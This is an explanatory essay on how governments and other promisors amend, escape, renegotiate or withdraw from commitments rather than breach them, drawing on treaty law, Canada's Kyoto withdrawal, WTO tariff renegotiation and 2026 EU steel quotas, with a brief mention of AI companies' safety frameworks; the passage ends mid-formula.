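# Changing a commitment instead of breaking it: amendment, renegotiation and withdrawal, and how to count them

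## What it means to change a commitment instead of breaking it

A commitment is a promise about future conduct. States make commitments in treaties, governments in budget laws, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies in the safety policies they publish. Almost every commitment comes with some way of changing it, so a party that foresees trouble can often alter its promise, or leave the agreement that contains it, before doing anything the old wording forbids. Anyone judging whether the party kept its word then has to check whether the wording changed, as well as what the party did.

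Suppose a government has promised to hold its budget deficit, the amount by which its spending exceeds its revenue, to 3% of gross domestic product for each calendar year. In May the finance ministry forecasts a deficit of 4%. The government can cut spending until the deficit falls to 3%, or let it reach 4% and break the limit. If the rule contains an escape clause, the government can invoke it. It can also amend the limit, say to 4.5%, or leave the agreement that imposes it.

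### The routes out of an obligation

If a government has committed to limiting its deficit, cutting spending to meet the limit is ordinary compliance, and letting the deficit exceed it is a breach, which is a failure to do what the wording in force at the time requires. An escape clause permits temporary departure from an obligation under stated conditions, such as a deep recession. Helfer's survey of how treaties make room for change, *Flexibility in International Agreements*, describes escape as a step that one party takes alone, suspending its obligations without leaving the treaty or violating it. An amendment changes the wording of a commitment by the procedure that the text or the law provides. When the promisor agrees the change with the other parties, the amendment is a renegotiation. Withdrawal is lawful exit from an agreement, usually after a notice period, and it ends the obligation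 for the party that leaves.

Escape and amendment can look alike in the year of the recession, since both allow a 4% deficit. But after an escape, the government faces the 3% limit again as soon as the conditions lapse, while an amended limit of 4.5% stays until somebody changes it back. In *Rational Design in Motion*, Thompson calls flexibility "adaptive" when certain parties may depart from rules that stay in place, and "transformative" when the rules change for everyone.

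| Route | Deficit at year's end | Limit at year's end | Would a count of breaches include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut spending | 3% | 3% | No |
| Carry on regardless | 4% | 3% | Yes |
| Invoke the escape clause | 4% | 3%, suspended for now | No, if the stated conditions hold |
| Amend the limit | 4% | 4.5% | No |
| Withdraw | 4% | None for this government | No, if the notice has run out |

Four of the five rows end with the same deficit, and a person counting breaches would record one of them.

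That result follows from how lawyers define a breach. Under Article 12 of the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a state breaches an obligation when its act does not conform to what the obligation requires. Article 13 adds that the obligation must bind the state when the act occurs. These articles govern only what states owe under international law, but the same reasoning applies to any promisor, such as a ministry or a company, whose conduct is tested against the wording in force.

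Whether the government breaches its commitment therefore depends partly on when the change takes effect. If the amendment to 4.5% takes effect in October, the year-end deficit of 4% complies. If it takes effect the following February, the government has already breached the 3% limit, and the new limit applies only to later years. Notice periods matter in a similar way. According to Helfer, exit clauses most often require twelve or six months' notice. Under a six-month clause, a government that gives notice on 1 June is free on 1 December, before the year closes. Under a twelve-month clause, the limit still binds it on 31 December, so the 4% deficit is a breach even though the government has already given notice.

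Some departures are not recorded in the text. The promisee, the party to whom the commitment is owed, can release the promisor. Under Article 20 of the United Nations code, a particular act is not wrongful towards a state that has validly consented to it, within the limits of that consent. Forgiveness after the fact has a narrower effect. Under Article 45, an injured state that has waived its claim can no longer pursue it, but the article does not make the earlier act lawful. The code also contains a few excuses that apply even if they aren't written into the treaty. Force majeure, for instance, covers an irresistible or unforeseen event that makes performance materially impossible. A 4% forecast would be unlikely to qualify, because a government can still cut spending, even if the cuts are unwelcome.

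The October amendment is an example of pre-emptive weakening, an amendment that lowers an obligation before the promisor would have breached the old wording. It is not a breach, but whether it should count as noncompliance is disputed. Many amendments serve other purposes, such as correcting mistakes, replacing an outdated measure or strengthening a commitment. Withdrawal can also be harmless. Helfer describes states that leave one treaty because they are joining a newer one on the same subject, which updates their obligations without reducing them overall.

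### Why exact wording leads to amendment

A precise commitment is a promise worded exactly enough that an outsider can tell whether the promisor kept it. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) treats precision as one of three properties that make an arrangement more or less law-like, along with obligation (whether the rule legally binds) and delegation (whether a third party, such as a court, has authority to interpret and apply it). In its account, a precise rule leaves less room for reasonable interpretation. For example, a community that sets a speed limit has decided in advance what it will not accept, while one that bans reckless driving leaves the decision until afterwards, usually to a court that looks at the facts of the case.

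Suppose instead that the government had promised "sound public finances" without giving a number. With a deficit of 4%, it could argue that borrowing in a recession is sound, and it would have no reason to amend the promise. Between states, there is often no court to reject that argument. Abbott and colleagues observe that where such institutions are weak, the parties bound by a vague norm are mostly the ones who interpret it, and that many treaty provisions are too general for anyone to meaningfully assess compliance. Under a 3% limit, the government could not make this argument, because a 4% deficit clearly exceeds the limit. If it has ruled out compliance and has no escape clause to use, it must change the limit, withdraw or break the rule.

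Pre-emptive weakening is mainly a problem with precise commitments, and it complicates the case for them. Exact wording makes a breach easy to detect, which gives a party that is about to commit one a reason to get the wording changed first. A record with no breaches may therefore mean only that the promise was too vague for anyone to prove a failure, or that it was precise and the promisor changed it before breaking it.

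Vague wording does not leave the promisor free if a court or another third party has the authority to decide what it means. A precise rule is also not always strict. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A sign asking them to drive slowly may slow them down, while a limit of 55 will not. Similarly, a government that runs a surplus can keep to a 3% deficit limit for decades without effort.

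The 3% limit is also precise only if the text settles what counts as a deficit, who measures it and over what period. If the text does not specify whether a state-owned railway's borrowing counts, the government can move spending onto the railway's books and report 2.9%. Helfer calls this kind of self-serving reading auto-interpretation and lists it among the informal ways states loosen their treaties. If the text does settle the point, the government has to amend the definition to do the same. The amendment weakens the obligation but leaves the 3% figure unchanged, so an assessor who compares only headline numbers will miss it.

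### Why parties leave room for change, and why they limit it

People drafting a commitment cannot foresee every circumstance in which it will apply. A recession, a war or a new technology can make a sensible promise far too expensive or pointless. Helfer compares the clauses that deal with such changes to insurance policies. They make an agreement less risky to sign, so more states join and all of them can accept more demanding terms. Once the agreement is in force, they give a party whose costs have risen sharply a lawful way to adjust. He argues that widespread violation is more likely without that option. Some scholars he cites go further and regard occasional noncompliance itself as a safety valve.

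There is also a legal reason to distinguish change from breach. Abbott and colleagues use the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between primary rules, which require or forbid conduct, and secondary rules, which confer powers to create, modify or extinguish primary rules. The 3% limit is a primary rule, and the clause on how to amend it is a secondary rule. A government that follows the clause uses a power that the same text, or the law behind it, gives it.

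Still, a promise constrains little if its maker can rewrite it at will. If the government may raise the limit whenever the forecast exceeds it, the limit will tend to end up a little above the forecast, and nobody can plan around it. States that would prefer to cooperate also have less reason to invest in complying if they expect their partners to withdraw when compliance becomes inconvenient. In Helfer's view, drafters must decide how easy to make change, because rules that make it too easy invite opportunism, while rules that make it too hard either deter states from joining or lead to open violations when compliance becomes more burdensome.

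Drafters therefore make commitments harder to change. They may require notice, a waiting period, a large majority, compensation for those who lose by the change, or disclosure to a monitoring body. They may also include a non-backsliding clause, which forbids or discourages replacing an obligation with a weaker one. Each of these terms usually restricts only one way of changing or leaving a commitment, so it has to be read alongside the others. For example, a ban on weaker amendments achieves little in a treaty that any member can leave on six months' notice.

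### Who must agree to the change

How much a change should worry an assessor depends heavily on who had the power to make it. Helfer sorts the devices for changing treaty commitments by whether one state can use them alone or all the parties must decide together. Outside treaties, some promisors need nobody else's agreement to change a commitment and needed none to make it.

Most treaty amendments need the consent of the parties they bind, so a government usually cannot change its promise on its own. Article 39 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that sets the general rules for treaties, lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement. For treaties with many members, Article 40 gives every contracting state the right to be told of a proposed amendment and to take part in the decision, unless the treaty says otherwise. An amendment does not bind a member that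 declines to join it. If the 3% limit were in a treaty among ten states and seven of them accepted 4.5%, the old limit would still apply between those seven and the other three.

A party can withdraw on its own, but only on terms that all the parties accepted earlier. Under Article 42 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a party may leave only as the treaty or the Convention allows. The other members cannot veto a departure that meets those terms, though the notice period gives them time to respond. Helfer notes that most exit clauses do not require a reason. Escape clauses work the same way, except that the party remains a member and its obligations resume.

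A commitment is easiest to change when the promisor can act alone. A legislature that writes a deficit limit into an ordinary budget law can usually pass another law to raise it, and a company that publishes a policy about its own conduct can publish a new version. Either may have bound itself to a procedure, such as a special majority or board approval, but its own people carry out that procedure. Those the promise was meant to benefit, such as taxpayers, customers or the public, cannot refuse the change. They may protest, vote the government out or take their business elsewhere, but only if they notice. Since no negotiating partner keeps a record, an assessor has to find the wording in force when the promisor first made the commitment and compare it with later versions.

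AI safety frameworks belong to this last group. A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publishes capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which it commits to specified safeguards. For example, a company might promise that if tests show a model could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until specified protections against misuse and theft are in place. Because the commitment is conditional, it may place no burden on the company for years and then a heavy one within weeks of a model reaching the threshold. Its precision depends on whether the text defines "substantial help", names the tests and specifies the protections. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, count 12 companies that published or updated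 such a framework in 2025. They add that most such initiatives are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into legal requirements.

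## Checking the right to leave: withdrawal from treaties

A company can replace a published policy overnight, but a state that wants to leave a treaty needs a legal basis and usually has to give notice. An assessor can therefore check the withdrawal against a legal text, just as they would check the state's conduct. Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties* that a withdrawal that ignores the treaty's conditions has no effect. The state remains a party and may be in breach if it stops performing its obligations.

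### Where the right to leave comes from

Suppose the 3% deficit limit is in a treaty among ten states and one of them wants to leave. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, it may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Unless the other nine consent, the assessor has to look for an exit clause in the treaty.

Treaties usually include a withdrawal clause. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the public register of treaties. She found withdrawal clauses in 70% of them and escape clauses in 19%. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no end date. Koremenos thinks the finer terms of these clauses, such as the length of notice or a rule that others must approve an escape, stop states from using them opportunistically,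 so she does not conclude that the clauses make treaties soft.

Withdrawal terms vary widely. For *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) reviewed the handbooks that the United Nations and other bodies publish for treaty drafters, and found treaties that allow exit at any time, treaties that rule it out for an initial number of years, and treaties that permit it only at fixed intervals or on a single occasion. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the victims of war, a denunciation (another word for withdrawal) normally takes effect after a year, but a state that gives notice during a war stays bound until peace. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let either party leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Since the party made that decision itself, an outsider could check little more than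 whether it had given notice and named the events.

The law is much less clear when a treaty contains no exit clause and no end date. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention presumes that states may not leave such a treaty. A state can rebut the presumption by showing that the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and must give at least twelve months' notice. Helfer traces this wording to a compromise. Humphrey Waldock, one of the lawyers who prepared the draft, had proposed listing the treaties that a state could leave, such as trade agreements and alliances, and those that it could not, such as peace settlements and boundary treaties. His colleagues were divided over the lists, and the final text refers only to the treaty's "nature".

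In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The United Nations Human Rights Committee concluded that no state could leave the Covenant. It reasoned that the omission was deliberate, since a protocol to the Covenant and other human rights treaties of the period did contain such clauses, and that the rights belonged to the people living in a country, whatever their government decided. The Secretary-General also rejected the withdrawal, but on the ground that it needed the consent of every other party. When Senegal denounced two conventions on the law of the sea in 1971, arguing that they favoured wealthier countries, the United Kingdom refused to accept the denunciation as valid. An assessor may only be able to record that the lawfulness of such an exit is disputed.

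A state also usually cannot withdraw from a single article of a treaty. Under Article 44, a right to withdraw covers the whole treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise. Some states have tried to get around this by leaving a treaty and ratifying it again with a reservation, a statement by which a state excludes or alters a term for itself. Helfer mentions Caribbean countries that tried this with a human rights treaty, using a reservation about the death penalty. Where this works, leaving and rejoining has the effect of an amendment that the other parties never approved.

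Article 41 also lets some of the parties change the rules only among themselves, as long as the treaty does not prohibit the change and the change leaves the other parties' rights and duties intact and does not undermine the treaty's purpose. If the 3% limit exists to protect all ten states from each other's borrowing, an agreement among seven of them to raise it would probably not meet these conditions. Trade treaties have their own procedure for renegotiating tariffs.

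A government with no withdrawal clause to rely on may argue that circumstances have changed. Article 62 allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. Under Article 65, it must also notify the other parties of its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections.

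### Notice, and the obligations that survive it

Article 67 requires a state to send the other parties a written instrument of withdrawal, so a speech or press release does not end its membership. The date that matters to an assessor is therefore often a few days or months later than the date reported in the newspapers. Article 68 lets the state revoke the instrument until it takes effect. Governments sometimes use notice as leverage. The United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on air transport to force a change in airline liability rules, and took back the notice once it had succeeded.

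A state's obligations continue during the notice period, even if it tries to skip it. According to Helfer, the United States did not give the twelve months' notice that Article 56 requires when it left a protocol giving the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over consular disputes. If the withdrawal was valid, the protocol would have bound the United States for another year under that rule, and any refusal to appear before the court during that year could have been a breach.

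Under Article 70, withdrawal releases a state from further performance from the date it takes effect, but it does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that the treaty had already created. If the government in the example ran a 4% deficit in 2023 and left the treaty in 2025, the 2023 deficit would still be a breach and the other states could still pursue it. Under Article 43, a state that withdraws also keeps any treaty duty that it owes under another source of international law. An assessor who finds that the exit was lawful therefore still has to look for earlier breaches and parallel obligations.

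### How often states leave, and how leaving differs from breaking

Helfer's 2005 study was, by his account, the first comprehensive attempt to count treaty exits. Using the records of the United Nations and other treaty offices, he found 1,547 denunciations of and withdrawals from multilateral treaties (those with more than two parties) from 1945 to 2004. Since 1975, a state had left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days on average. The exits were concentrated in a small share of treaties. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had ever lost a member this way. Older treaties were more likely to have lost one. Among those concluded in the first five years after the war, 14% had.

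Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, built a second dataset from the United Nations Treaty Series. The totals differ considerably.

| | Helfer | Schmidt |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1945–2004 | 1945–2010 |
| Multilateral treaties | 5,416 | 2,579 |
| Ratifications | 32,021 | 74,255 |
| Withdrawals | 1,547 | 1,430 |
| Withdrawals per 100 ratifications | 4.8 | 1.9 |

The rates in the last row are one total divided by the other, and they differ mostly because the two compilers counted ratifications differently. At either rate, withdrawal is uncommon but routine. Neither withdrawal total shows how many states left to avoid a breach. Helfer's sources rarely give a motive, and his count includes states clearing out obsolete treaties or replacing them with newer ones. He left out bilateral treaties, threats to leave, and withdrawal notices that states cancelled before they took effect. Schmidt classes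 only 572 of the 1,430 withdrawals as unilateral, meaning one state left while the others remained bound.

Helfer thinks political scientists are mistaken when they put exit and breach together as "defection" from cooperation, as they often do. A state that leaves a treaty has to announce it, while a state that breaks one can often hide it. Lawful exit also protects a state from the treaty's tribunals and sanctions for what it does afterwards, and gives the remaining parties no right to suspend their own obligations in return. But a state that leaves gives up its seat at the treaty's meetings and its say over future rules, while a state that violates the treaty usually keeps both. Different people may also be responsible for exit and breach. In the United States, Congress can put the country in breach by refusing money or passing a conflicting law, while on the conventional view the president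 can withdraw from a treaty without Congress.

The effect of exit on a state's reputation is harder to determine. Some lawyers have been hostile to the practice, and Wilfred Jenks called it "a mask for anarchy". Helfer thinks a state that follows the procedure and explains itself shows a somewhat backhanded respect for the law, especially when it could have stayed and cheated. But he also thinks that withdrawing from a large package of obligations may do more lasting damage than breaking one of them.

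These differences support counting exit and breach separately. To decide whether an exit that avoided a breach should count against a state's record of kept commitments, an assessor also needs to know what the state was about to do.

### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol is the 1997 climate agreement that set emission targets for rich countries. Canada ratified it in 2002. Canada's target was to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 6% below 1990 levels by the 2008–2012 period, according to the Toronto Star's *Hitting Bottom* (2011). JURIST's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto protocol on climate change* (2011) gives the end of 2012 as the close of that phase. Canada's emissions instead "increased sharply", according to AFP's *Canada withdrawal from Kyoto is 'bad news'* (2011).

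On 12 December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave the Kyoto Protocol. According to the research institute IISD (2011), he invoked a "legal right to formally withdraw" and said the decision formalised the government's position since 2006 that it would not implement the Protocol. *Canada Formally Abandons Kyoto Protocol* (Curry and McCarthy, 2011) reported his estimate that staying would force Canada to spend about $14 billion on foreign carbon credits because it was so far behind its target.

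*Why Canada Should Not Withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol* (Bankes, 2011) explains that Article 27 let a party give notice of withdrawal once the Protocol had been in force for it for three years. The withdrawal would take effect one year after the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records, received the notice. According to the depositary notification (United Nations, 2011), Canada gave notice on 15 December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the commitment period closed. If Canada had sent the notice in January 2012, the Protocol would still have bound it on the last day of the period.

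Dufour (2012), in *Le retrait du Canada du Protocole de Kyoto et le droit international*, concluded that Canada had withdrawn legally. The paper also deals with abuse of rights and state responsibility. A document from the United Nations climate secretariat (UNFCCC, 2014), prepared for the enforcement branch of the Protocol's compliance system, records the same two dates.

If Canada had stayed, it would almost certainly have been in breach when the period ended, because its emissions were well above its target. It could have complied by buying credits to cover the excess, as the minister's $14 billion estimate assumed, but the government had said for five years that it would not implement the Protocol.

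Canada seems to have left before it could miss its target, even though it had been a party for all but 16 days of the five years and Article 70 of the Vienna Convention preserves obligations that arose before an exit. The target covered the period as a whole, so a country could emit too much in the first four years and still comply by cutting emissions or buying credits later. A final shortfall could not exist until the period closed, and by then the target no longer bound Canada. An assessor should therefore be wary of long compliance periods, because they give a state more time to see failure coming and leave.

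Canada kept some of its obligations. Christiana Figueres, the United Nations climate chief, said in UN News' *Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto Protocol regrettable* that the country was still legally obliged to reduce its emissions under the parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Under Article 27, a state that leaves the Convention also leaves the Protocol, but Canada had left only the Protocol. The remaining obligation was much less exact. AFP described Kyoto as the only global treaty with targeted curbs on emissions. So Canada replaced a commitment that outsiders could check with one that was much harder to check, and a count of breaches would not show the change.

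### Whaling and landmines

The same question is harder to answer for whaling. Iceland left the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1992 and, with other pro-whaling countries, set up a rival body, the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission. It rejoined the convention in 2002. Helfer treats the withdrawal as an example of a state leaving a treaty to build an institution with competing norms. Canada, by contrast, left its treaty to escape a particular bill.

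To say whether Iceland avoided a breach by leaving, an assessor would have to compare its planned hunting with the catch the convention's rules allowed at the time. If Iceland meant to take more whales than those rules permitted, it would have been in breach had it stayed. If it mainly wanted a forum that suited it better, leaving avoided no violation, although it still removed a constraint on later hunting. A state that rejoins with a reservation may return to a weaker obligation than the one it left, so the assessor should also compare the terms of Iceland's membership in 2002 with those of 1992.

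The comparison is easier with the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. A member that wants mines for its border defences cannot stockpile or lay them without breaking the treaty, but it commits no breach if it withdraws first and acquires them only after its notice period ends.

Article 20 of the convention also requires a departing state to give "a full explanation of the reasons" for its withdrawal. This is unusual, as Helfer found that notices of withdrawal are generally letters of two or three paragraphs that simply give the date of departure. An assessor can use the explanation to see whether the government wants mines now or wants the freedom to acquire them if its security worsens. Acquiring mines now would have been a breach had the state stayed, but a state that only wants the freedom to do so would not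 yet have been in breach, so its exit is better described as the removal of a constraint. Governments choose what to put in these explanations, so it's worth comparing them with defence budgets and orders for equipment.

### What leaving costs

Schmidt's study tests whether other states cooperate less with a country after it withdraws from a treaty. Schmidt argues that the reaction comes from the treaty's other members, who are directly harmed by the broken relationship. Reputation theory instead predicts that every state should become more cautious, since withdrawal is public and shows that the country's promises are unreliable. Withdrawal might also have no effect of its own, if it only reflects a change of government or a shift in power that had already undermined cooperation.

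The working-paper version of Schmidt's article sets out the method. It starts from 222 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which a state was the first to leave a treaty unilaterally. Later exits from the same treaty are set aside because one departure can prompt others. For every year in the decade before and the decade after each exit, Schmidt counts how many treaties another state ratifies that the departing state has already joined. The study then compares members of the abandoned treaty with non-members, using a difference-in-differences design:

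Effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

In Schmidt's simplified illustration, members join an average of 1.5 treaties before the exit and 0.5 after it, while non-members go from 1 to 0.5. Members' average falls by 1 and non-members' by 0.5, so the effect of the exit is −0.5, or one treaty forgone for every two members. Subtracting the non-members' decline removes the influence of anything that would have reduced ratifications by everyone.

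This method requires the two groups to be comparable. Schmidt matches each member with non-members that had similar records of cooperation and trade with the departing state over the previous four years, and similar characteristics such as power and level of democracy. The two groups' ratifications followed similar paths before the exits. Schmidt also treated each exit as if it had happened two years earlier and found no significant fall then, which counts against the idea that cooperation was already declining.

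Remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with the departing state in the seven years after an exit. For a typical treaty with about 25 members, that means about 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368. The reduction was 5.3% after one year and peaked at 9.8% after four. Non-members did not change their behaviour significantly. Exits that attracted more public attention had larger effects, and exits from economic or security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects. The effect is modest, and a government facing a $14 billion bill might well accept it.

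The timing departed from the treaty's withdrawal clause in only 2 of the 222 cases, so nearly all of these exits were lawful in at least that respect. Other members still reacted. When the United States announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate accord, the chair of the Least Developed Countries group called it a "betrayal", although the country was following the exit rules. This fits Helfer's suspicion that a politically prominent exit can harm the state that leaves, but it weakens the idea that following the correct procedure protects a state's relations with its partners.

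The study cannot show whether leaving a treaty harms a state more or less than breaking it. States that stop complying do not appear in the register as withdrawals, so the study has no group of violators to compare with the states that withdrew. It also measures cooperation only by ratifications. Schmidt acknowledges that unobserved differences, such as how much the treaty mattered to each member, could still bias the results.

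The effects on the treaty itself are more mixed. In a follow-up study, Schmidt finds that withdrawal pushes the remaining members to reform that treaty, while damaged relations slow reform of other treaties. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) find that withdrawals do not generally cause international organisations to end, although a founding member's departure can hasten an organisation's end. When an economically powerful state leaves, the organisation seems more likely to survive, often because it reforms or the state comes back.

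## Checking what the change cost: renegotiated trade commitments

Canada could leave the Kyoto Protocol by giving a year's notice, without compensating the other parties. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, can withdraw a single promise and remain a member, but it has to offer its partners something of similar value or let them withdraw promises of their own. An assessor therefore has to check whether the member did either of these, as well as whether it followed the procedure.

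### Buying back a tariff promise

The promise is usually a tariff binding, which is the highest duty a member has agreed to charge on a product. A country that has bound its bicycle tariff at 5% may charge 2%, but it breaches the binding if it charges 6%. Negotiators also call a binding a concession, because countries trade them with one another.

*The General Agreement On Tariffs And Trade* (GATT), the 1940s treaty at the core of the WTO's rules, sets out in Article XXVIII how a member can change a binding. Members may make changes at the start of each three-year period. At other times they need authorisation, which the membership may give in special circumstances.

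The member has to negotiate with the country that originally bargained for the binding and with any country that has a "principal supplying interest", which usually means the largest current supplier. It also has to consult countries with a substantial interest in the product. These rules could leave out a small economy that depends on one export, so the WTO's *Understanding on the Interpretation of Article XXVIII* also gives a principal supplying interest to the country whose exports of the product to the member's market make up the largest share of its total exports.

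The parties then discuss compensation, normally lower tariffs on other goods. According to a summary by Occidental College, they should try to keep trade at least as open overall as it was before. If they cannot agree, the member may raise the tariff anyway. Its negotiating partners, and countries with a substantial interest, then have six months to withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions", after thirty days' written notice. A country with a substantial interest can also do this if the main parties reach a deal it finds unsatisfactory. Partners can respond to the increase in this way but cannot veto it, so Article XXVIII is weaker protection than the usual treaty rule that an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

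### An example with numbers

Suppose a country has bound its bicycle tariff at 5% and wants to raise it to 25%. A bicycle that costs $100 at the border would cost $125 after duty instead of $105. The country imports $200 million of bicycles a year, and its officials expect the new tariff to cut that by 40%, or $80 million.

Country A is the largest supplier, and Country B bargained for the original binding. Country C sells the importing country only $20 million of bicycles, but that is a tenth of its total exports, a much higher share than for A or B. All three are entitled to negotiate. The importing country offers to cut its shoe tariff from 15% to 5% and its furniture tariff from 10% to 4%, and expects these cuts to increase imports by $80 million.

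| Partner | Bicycle sales now ($m) | Expected loss ($m) | Expected gain on shoes and furniture ($m) | Balance ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 48 | 46 | −2 |
| B | 60 | 24 | 6 | −18 |
| C | 20 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 20 | +20 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The offer balances in total, but B loses $18 million. D gains $20 million even though it sells no bicycles, because a WTO member's tariff cuts normally apply to every other member. B will probably ask for a cut on something it exports. If the talks fail and the country raises its bicycle tariff without compensating anyone, B can respond by raising its own tariff on the country's machinery, for example, until B buys about $24 million less. If the bicycle tariff rises on 1 March, B must act by 1 September, so its notice must arrive by about the start of August.

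All these losses and gains are forecasts. If bicycle imports fell by 60% instead of 40%, the loss would be $120 million and the offer would cover only two-thirds of it. The right to retaliate is also worth less to some partners than to others. If C buys very little from the country, raising tariffs may hurt C's own consumers more than the country's exporters. An assessor should therefore check which partners accepted the compensation, as well as whether the total looks fair.

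### Steel in the European Union

The European Union (EU) is using Article XXVIII to support a much larger change. From 2019 it protected its steelmakers with a safeguard, a measure the WTO allows when imports have injured or threaten to injure an industry. The safeguard let in a quota of steel without extra duty and charged 25% on imports above the quota. It was due to expire on 30 June 2026.

Its replacement is the European Parliament and Council's *Addressing the negative trade-related effects of global overcapacity* (2026), a regulation that sets a duty-free quota of 18,345,922 tonnes a year and doubles the duty on imports above that quota to 50%. The cut reported in the Brussels Times' *EU to slash steel import quotas by 47% under new 2026 deal* (2026) is relative to the 2024 safeguard quotas, which implies that they came to about 35 million tonnes. The regulation exempts only Iceland,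 Liechtenstein and Norway, so it also covers other countries with EU trade agreements.

The law firm CMS points out in *Unprecedented EU Steel Regulation targets global overcapacity* that the EU adopted the regulation outside the WTO's agreement on safeguards. The EU has in effect replaced an escape with something closer to an amendment. The regulation states that steel measures need a long-term perspective and schedules an evaluation by June 2029 and every three years after that.

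Without a safeguard to permit it, a 50% duty would breach any steel binding set at a lower rate, unless the EU changed the binding. EU Reporter's *EU steel industry* (2026) reported in April that the European Commission was negotiating with trading partners under Article XXVIII to make the measure compatible with WTO rules. Under the regulation, the Commission must consider any agreements from those talks when it divides the quota among countries, so a partner may be compensated with a larger share of the steel quota.

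How generous a country's share looks depends on the base year. The EU set the total by applying imports' 2013 share of its market, about 13%, to steel consumption in 2024. It chose 2013 because global overcapacity had not yet affected trade. An exporter whose sales grew after 2013 would prefer a later year. The total also limits what the Commission can offer, since a larger share for one country leaves less for the others. The Commission can change the total, but it must stay between 14.4 and 22.2 million tonnes.

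Some countries have secured their own EU steel quotas. South Korea received 2.073 million tonnes (Lee, 2026, *Korea secures 2.07 mil. ton dedicated EU steel quota under new TRQ*). India would get 1.64 million tonnes under its draft trade agreement with the EU. It currently exports about four million tonnes to the EU (ETV Bharat, 2026, *India Gets 6.94 Lakh Tonnes Of Steel Quota Annually For Exports*). India could also compete for shared quotas, but much of its present trade could face the 50% duty.

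The duty has applied since 1 July 2026, and the negotiations have continued. When the rules took effect, CDE Almería's *Entran en vigor nuevas normas para proteger a la industria siderúrgica* (2026) reported that the Article XXVIII talks were ongoing, that the implementing regulation would last at most six months, and that the Commission would resubmit it to member states before the end of 2026. SMM (2026) reported that the Commission consulted companies and foreign governments in September and October on how the quotas were working, but the consultation itself did not change them. Traders cited in Silva's *Asian, North African exporters seek EU TRQ adjustments* (2026) said that in late November Japan and South Korea were pressing for larger quotas on flat steel and European steelmakers planned to oppose them.

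An assessor in December 2026 could not yet say what the change had cost the EU. Whether it was lawful is a separate question. Article XXVIII lets a member act without agreement, so unfinished talks do not by themselves make the duty a breach. But if the EU began charging 50% before it had the right to exceed its bindings, it would be in breach for those months, even if it later compensated everyone. The regulation says the EU should design and apply the measure in full compliance with WTO rules, but that is the EU's statement of intent about its own conduct. An assessor would need the date the EU changed each binding and a record of what it offered.

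Britain's approach is an even clearer example of weakening a commitment in advance. Financial Express' *Steel import curbs by UK, Canada under WTO scrutiny* reports that Britain proposed raising its bound (maximum) steel duties to as much as 50% on 388 tariff lines, or product categories. Britain said this would also give it room to raise tariffs on other products later. It called the proposal a legitimate use of its right to modify concessions. Canada defended its own steel quotas by citing urgency and steel diverted by American tariffs. India, China, Brazil and others asked Britain how it had calculated the changes and what compensation it would offer.

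They put these questions at a November meeting of the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods, where members can raise complaints without starting a legal dispute. EU and British steel measures had also come up at the Committee on Safeguards in October, according to the WTO (2026). The WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026) reports that members had listed only 35% of the 241 concerns raised since 1995 as fully or partly resolved. A complaint in the Council shows that a partner objects but does not establish a breach.

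### When the payment comes after the breach

The United States withdrew its gambling commitment under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, the WTO's treaty on services, only after losing a dispute over that commitment. The EU, by contrast, started negotiating before its new steel duty applied.

Withdrawing the commitment, like leaving a whole treaty, could not make earlier conduct comply. Compensation for a withdrawal makes up for the access that partners will lose in future. An assessor should therefore record the gambling case as two separate entries, a breach and a later lawful change, even if the United States compensated its partners in full. Otherwise a government that broke a promise, waited for a ruling and then compensated its partners for withdrawing the promise could have the same record as one that compensated them before changing its conduct.

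### Why the price matters

Penalizing governments for changing a commitment discourages opportunism, but it also makes an emergency worse for a government that needs relief. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that the penalty is justified. They say an agreement can last longer with an escape clause that carries a penalty than with no escape clause, but that governments would use a clause without a penalty so often that the agreement would achieve little.

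Their model has two countries that set tariffs against each other year after year. Each does best in a given year by raising its own tariff while the other keeps its tariff low, but both do better if both keep tariffs low than if both raise them. Every year, pressure from domestic firms changes unpredictably, and with it the gain from breaking the agreement, which they call B. Without an escape clause, each country cooperates until the other cheats and then refuses to cooperate ever again. The agreement is secure only if

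largest possible B < δ/(1 − δ) × (P − N)

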